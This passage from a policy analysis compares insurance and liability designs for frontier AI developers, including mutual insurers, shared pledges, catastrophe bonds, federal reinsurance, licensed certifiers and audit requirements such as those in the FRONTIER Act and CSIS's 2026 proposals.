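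Ordinary insurers probably would not sell that much cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit. Trout expects the supply to fail much above $500 million.

Developers would then have good reason to form a mutual, which returns any surplus to its members. If they did not, the government could compel insurers to cover them jointly, at a higher price. Trout rejects a broader law with limits of around $100 million per developer. Under such a law, insurers would compete for the business and wait to learn about the risk from losses, while the largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

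The mutual and Trout's mandate both cover harm, not false statements. An insurer would therefore have good reason to examine safety tests and perhaps compute totals, but hardly any reason to ask where the training data came from.

### Too few members, and losses that strike together

Shipowners' mutuals cover more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, but they spread the risk across thousands of ships. A mutual for frontier AI developers might have five members. If each had a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a $2 billion loss, the pool would have to collect $200 million a year to break even. One disaster would use up ten years of premiums, and the chance of at least one in the first year would be almost 10 per cent.

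Members of a mutual could promise to pay more after a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of every licensed reactor contributes when an accident at any reactor is large enough. If five AI developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would have to pledge $400 million. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar scheme of shared liability, which would give developers a reason to monitor one another and perhaps form a mutual. It cites the mutuals of large American law firms as evidence that competitors can insure each other.

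A pledge is less useful if the same event ruins everyone who made it. Cyber insurers already have this problem. They can't spread the risk by covering customers in different places or industries, as property insurers do with hurricanes, so they need more expensive capital and can sell fewer policies. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) uses this to argue for federal reinsurance. AI developers may rely on the same cloud software or adopt the same faulty safeguard. If a failure hit all of them, a mutual that covered only AI developers would have no unaffected members to fall back on.

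Several proposals would bring in money from outside the industry. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds add capital, but they put the investors' money at risk, whereas a developer that posts a bond on a compute total risks its own.

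Government help can still leave insurers some reason to be careful. In the American terrorism insurance programme, the government pays most of the loss above a threshold. When total losses stay below limits set by law, it must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums, as AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains. Weil accepts that such arrangements won't price the most extreme risks. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so Weil also wants public oversight of those risks.

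A bond on a stated fact avoids the pooling problem. Each developer puts up money against its own claim, so the scheme works even if only one developer joins.

### One insurer or many?

A mutual with a monopoly would not lose customers to rivals that check less, and it would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

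Another drawback of a monopoly is that an insurer covering every frontier developer could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's usual standard of care low, because courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout acknowledges that such an insurer might even oppose improvements. Trout's remedy is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

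Antitrust law is another difficulty, because a mutual would bring rivals together to agree on safety standards and exchange information. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that developers who share safety information directly could break antitrust law, and proposes that a third party handle the information. A mutual is only partly a third party, because the competitors own it. American law exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust rules where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts. If insurance were compulsory, a mutual that refused to admit a new developer could keep it out of the market, so the law requiring insurance should probably guarantee fair terms for joining the mutual.

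### Certificates instead of insurance

Ball would have the government license private certifiers instead. A developer could choose to join, and its certifier would audit it every year against published safety standards. In return, victims could not sue the developer when someone else misused its model. The developer would lose that protection if it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, so lying to the certifier could expose it to costly lawsuits.

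The idea draws on Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's "regulatory markets", in which companies choose among competing private regulators. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which Ball notes would be subject to the scheme. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that turned the proposal into model legislation.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their certifiers, and compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A developer could shop for a lenient certifier and use the certificate as legal cover. Ball answers that if the government revoked a negligent certifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the government might hesitate to punish several companies for one company's failure, especially if most of the industry used the same certifier.

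The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to get an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor and the developer could hold no financial interest in each other, and the audit fee could not depend on the result. These rules are an improvement, though the developer would still choose the auditor. They would also seem to stop a mutual from auditing its own members, since the members own it. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, an earlier draft would have shielded these verifiers from liability. That is nearly the opposite of what Weil recommends.

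States are already taking up certification. Weil reports that Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five certifiers. Their approval would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it. A similar California bill, SB 813, failed this session.

The designs differ most in whose money is at risk.

| Design | Who pays if things go wrong | Who checks | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
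| Ordinary warranty policy | The insurer | Mostly the buyer | The buyer's loss from a false representation |
| Bond | The developer | A neutral verifier, helped by informants | Proof that the stated fact is false |
| Policy that requires attestation or an audit | The insurer | The attestation verifier or auditor | A covered loss |
| Mutual insurer | All member developers | The mutual and its members | Harm caused by a member |
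| Narrow mandate | A mutual or a group of insurers | The same body | One of the named catastrophes |
| Licensed certifier | Nobody, though the developer can lose legal protection | The certifier | None |

### What CSIS would have the government do

In September 2026, CSIS proposed four measures that would help meet several of the missing conditions: a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a working group of state insurance regulators, a phased federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, and licensed independent verifiers.

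The database would help insurers estimate how often AI systems cause harm. It would do less to expose false claims about training, because a developer can hide a training run or train on a pirated book without causing an incident. The backstop would address the shortage of capital, and licensed verifiers could supply expertise that insurers lack. The regulators' working group might help insurers agree on what an AI policy covers, which would make it easier to establish when a policy should pay out.

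CSIS mainly wants to make insurance available so that businesses adopt AI faster, and its measures would not by themselves make a developer pay for a false statement. The backstop could change that if the government, in return for bearing a developer's largest losses, demanded attested compute totals and complete test records and required the developer to post a bond on both.
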